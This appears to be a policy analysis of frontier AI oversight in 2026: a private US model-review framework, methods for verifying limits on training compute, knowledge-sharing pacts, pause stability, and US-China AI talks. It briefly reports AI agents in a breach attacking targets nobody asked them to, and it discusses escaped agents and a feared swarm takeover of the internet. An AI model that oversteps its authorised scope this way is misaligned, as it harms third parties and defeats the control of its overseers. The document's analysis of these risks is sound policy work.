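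Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings and were interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall once users have downloaded them. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. Officials will therefore see a nearly finished model but little of how it was trained, and may learn nothing about an early model that a company is using internally.

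Secrecy about reviews could also make it harder for developers to agree to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that breaks such an agreement gains a bigger lead the longer its new AI system stays hidden. The government could remove much of this effect by announcing when a review began, without revealing anything about the system.

The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that unreleased models cause, even though the administration finalised it only weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of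 R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, predicted a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House's September request about British testers had made the second question a practical one. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would replace this arrangement with a public one.

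### Staff cuts and the administration's defence

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is critical of the administration, doubts that the agencies in charge can do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. The White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by a further $700 million. The NSA had avoided deep cuts but had lost leaders in what the Center calls a politically motivated purge. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on broader AI risks.

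The Center says Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April, but the model released then was Mythos Preview. This error doesn't affect the Center's point about staff. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build up their own experts before a crisis, but the US government lost many of its cybersecurity specialists shortly before the release of a model that made them more valuable.

The fact sheet on the order does not mention the cuts. It says the administration is working "hand-in-hand" with industry, unlike Biden's "top-down" approach, and wants the best and safest technology deployed rapidly. The order expands a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, and the June memorandum tells agencies to use special pay and create a reserve of outside AI experts. These steps may help eventually, but a new recruit cannot quickly replace someone who has spent twenty years defending government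 networks. CAISI already had technical staff testing models, which makes the decision to put other agencies in charge harder to defend on grounds of expertise.

### How well each prediction fits

The oversight prediction fits the first two months fairly well. The administration had built much of its AI policy on opposing regulation, so it seems unlikely that it already wanted to turn towards testing. Ramkumar said the release of Mythos had changed the government's whole conversation about AI. The order also matches what officials had learned, because it provides for measuring hacking ability and helping organisations fix software flaws. If the administration had only wanted to look active, it could have announced something much vaguer.

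The prediction of a faster arms race better fits who received the knowledge. The NSA took over the central decision, the threshold was classified, and CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing. The June memorandum sought the same advanced models for military and intelligence use. But neither June document provided money, and no Chinese measure can be clearly traced to the order. Some of the military provisions probably resulted more from the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic than from anything officials learned about Mythos.

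People on every side argued about keeping a lead over China, so those arguments don't help much in deciding between the two predictions. For example, the critics who said the June suspension endangered America's lead wanted fewer controls, while Lutnick said the work behind lifting the suspension had strengthened that lead.

The June suspension is better evidence about the effects of partial knowledge. Officials learned that someone could bypass a safeguard, but apparently did not know that many other models could do the same things without a bypass. The restrictions ended after the government and the company had examined the evidence for two weeks. A capable testing unit with the authority to speak first might have prevented the suspension or found a better reason for it.

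The response to Mythos is also weaker evidence of government understanding of model training than it might seem. Officials reacted to what a finished model could do, which they learned from Anthropic and then from Amazon. Little in the public record suggests that they asked what data, compute or post-training had made the model so good at finding flaws. They would need some of that knowledge to predict when another developer, in the United States or China, would match that ability.

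## Whether rival states could check limits on training

The main reply to the race argument is that governments that understand training could agree to limit it. Rival states race partly because neither can see whether the other is holding back, and a limit that both could check would remove some of that uncertainty. So far governments have mostly used what they know about chips and training to compete, but inspectors would need the same knowledge to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

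The 1963 test ban covered only the tests that each side could detect with its own instruments. Satellites can spot a very large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. Developers use the same hardware to train useful and dangerous models, so checking limits on training requires inspections inside the data centre.

### How an inspection would work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that later researchers have built on. Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations without approval. The checks would go roughly as follows:

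1. Chipmakers record every AI chip they sell, and owners report where each one is. Inspectors visit data centres and count the chips.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
3. Developers declare their training runs and keep a transcript of each, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
4. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips, and the developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from.
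5. The two sides securely repeat part of the declared training to confirm that it would have produced those weights.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The transcripts could also show what share of the training used reinforcement learning, or whether the data included examples of cyberattacks, so a treaty could limit more than compute.

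Random checks can be efficient. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors read the logs of 150 chips chosen at random, the chance that none of the 2,000 is among them is about 0.98^150, or 5 per cent. If the developer used only 200 chips, inspectors would have to check about 1,500 for the same chance of detecting the run.

Inspectors could also add up chip time. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would need records that account for about 97 per cent of the total.

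Electricity meters are a cruder check, since chips that a developer declares idle should draw little power. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive inspectors.

### What inspectors could do today

Countries could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to check that no chips were removed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff also need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart judge that most other methods need years of research.

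| Task | Available now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Visits, cameras, sales records | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Monitoring data centres | Satellite images, power readings | Records of network traffic that both sides trust |
| Checking declared runs | Interviews, whistleblowers | Secure chip logs, and re-running work without leaking it |

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. A government that extracted the key could have a different machine answer while it moved the chip elsewhere.

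Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed such processors, secure compute meters and cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that do not exist at the standard a treaty would need.

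Some researchers are looking for ways to check compliance that don't depend on trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how a developer used its chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use complied with the agreement.

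Limits on connections between chips look more practical. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 2 bytes per number, one full exchange is 400 gigabytes, while text needs only a few bytes per token. If inspectors limited a group of 128 chips to an outside connection of 1 megabyte a second, the group could still send out about 250,000 tokens a second, but one exchange of gradients would take more than four days. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could impose this limit with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

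### Hidden sites, smaller runs and post-training

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden data centres is the part most likely to fail. Tracking new chips is easier because few companies make them. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three make the fast memory that AI chips need. By contrast, Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

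Old chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable, but that about a million might not be. If someone could use a million chips together, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

Small sites look ordinary from outside. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs an unusually large cooling plant for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need, again at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

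| Chips at a hidden site | Chance of finding it from outside | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 | Time for 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High, unless well concealed | 29 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | Fairly high, unless concealed | 289 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | Low | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 | Almost none | 79 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A limit of 10^26 operations, the American threshold, is therefore fairly easy to police. But a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, because dangerous models might not need more. A government could break the second limit in a month with the hardware in one container. Training DeepSeek V3 would have broken the first limit, and it used 2,048 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Splitting a run among several sites could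 also make it harder to detect.

Post-training makes limits harder to check. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate answers, which looks like ordinary use of a model and needs less communication between chips than pre-training does. Shavit acknowledges that his proposed verification system does not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models.

Limits on training will also become easier to evade over time. Even at the low end of Barnett's estimates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. Governments that want a limit they can check therefore have more reason to agree on one soon than to wait for perfect verification tools.

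### What inspection gives away

Inspections can also help the inspecting country compete. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) recounts a 2020 argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. Counting missiles teaches an inspector little about how to build one, but the transcript of a training run comes close to instructions for building the model. A list of data centres could also help a rival choose targets for sabotage.

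Hashes and secure re-running are supposed to solve this, but re-running requires a computer that neither the United States nor China could use to spy on the other. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". They also point out that access can often replace technology, so inspectors could do much of the work now if governments let them in. But this makes the methods available today the most intrusive. Anthropic heavily redacted the report by METR, an evaluator it had invited in, and would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less.

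The risk of exposing secrets depends on what inspectors need to see. They could count chips or limit connections without learning how a developer trains its models, but checking a rule about training data or reinforcement learning would reveal more. A simple limit on compute misses many dangerous models, but rivals may accept it more readily because checking it reveals little.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

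Some knowledge might be worth sharing with rivals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a technology race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

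An example with invented numbers shows why. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Sharing under a pact lowers the leader's payoff by 20 and raises the laggard's by 20. In a race, accidents lower each side's payoff by 5, and the laggard has a probability p of overtaking. The leader gets 80 from the pact and 95 − 100p from a race, so it prefers the pact if p is at least 0.15. The laggard gets 20 from the pact and 100p − 5 from a race, so it prefers the pact if p is no more than 0.25. Both sides therefore prefer the pact only when p is between 0.15 and 0.25, where the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader but still unlikely to overtake it.

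If both sides learn that their loss from accidents would be 15, not 5, the pact works for any p between 0.05 and 0.35. When both sides know the hazards, a pact is therefore possible across a wider range of gaps.

A leading state would have more success offering a laggard knowledge than money to stop its research. A laggard that took money would fall further behind until the leader had no reason to keep paying, so the laggard would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries would keep it close enough to resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. Stafford and Trager also find that a knowledge-sharing pact can survive without perfect monitoring.

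With AI, it is hard to find something safe to share. Nuclear engineers can help a country build a power station without explaining how to assemble a bomb, but most methods that improve a general-purpose model also improve its dangerous abilities. Even safety research can have this effect. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human ratings partly to make models safer, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

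Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Export controls, now used to hold rivals back, would then reward restraint. That incentive would weaken as China learned to make better chips of its own.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even a good agreement might not last. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying and it has less to copy as it gets closer. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months.

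The leader needs enough time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement fails once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months; if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, restraint is hardest for evenly matched rivals.

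Gan stresses that the numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. They also leave out the security risk of letting inspectors in. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it creates a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would probably have to limit the production of chips as well as their use.

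### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's warning, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

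He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He thought that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would be very useful now.

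*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Employees of frontier AI companies took up the subject in an open letter, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to the question of what pacing would involve.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed laws to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI could take over AI research. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay has little effect if its rivals carry on and its own smaller experiments continue.

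Critics object to Amodei as well as to his plan. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. This doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else decide how fast AI development should go.

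Others object to Amodei's position on China. He wants talks with Beijing but also wants to keep the chip controls, and he opposes any pause that might let an authoritarian state lead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of encouraging an AI cold war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop alone but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI powerful enough to give it overwhelming superiority.

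Amodei's position is consistent if a lead gives democracies time to be careful. But China has little reason to join a plan that promises to preserve the American lead, and the plan's third step depends on China joining.

### What China's leaders have said and done

China's Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to the official account, Xi Jinping then called for self-reliance in AI, including advanced chips and basic software, and for the state to mobilise the whole country's resources. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans.

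Supporters of either prediction could cite this meeting. China's leaders heard an expert's lecture and came out in favour of both racing and caution. But the lecture probably caused neither position, since Beijing's chip funds and its first rules for chatbots were already in place. At most, the meeting suggests that learning about AI does not push leaders in only one direction.

China has also built safety bodies. Belfield notes that a Party document had already committed the country to creating one by 2024. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas Britain's AISI is a single government body with its own testers. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation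 on AI, and in September a revised national safety framework discussed the danger of losing control of AI.

These steps make it harder to claim that Beijing ignores the risks, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept limits on training. China already makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security, but those rules mostly concern what chatbots say, and a government can enforce them without slowing its developers. An offer to let foreigners count China's chips would be better evidence.

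### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI, and it included no way to check compliance.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a September 2026 summit in Washington to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings before the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, except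 that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). On 11 November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). New American rules to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips took effect eight days later.

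An incident channel requires much less of the two countries than an inspection does. Each government decides what to report, and neither has to let inspectors into its data centres. The channel could still reduce the risk that one side mistakes an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. To settle that, officials in both countries will need to understand the technology well enough to agree on which incidents are serious.
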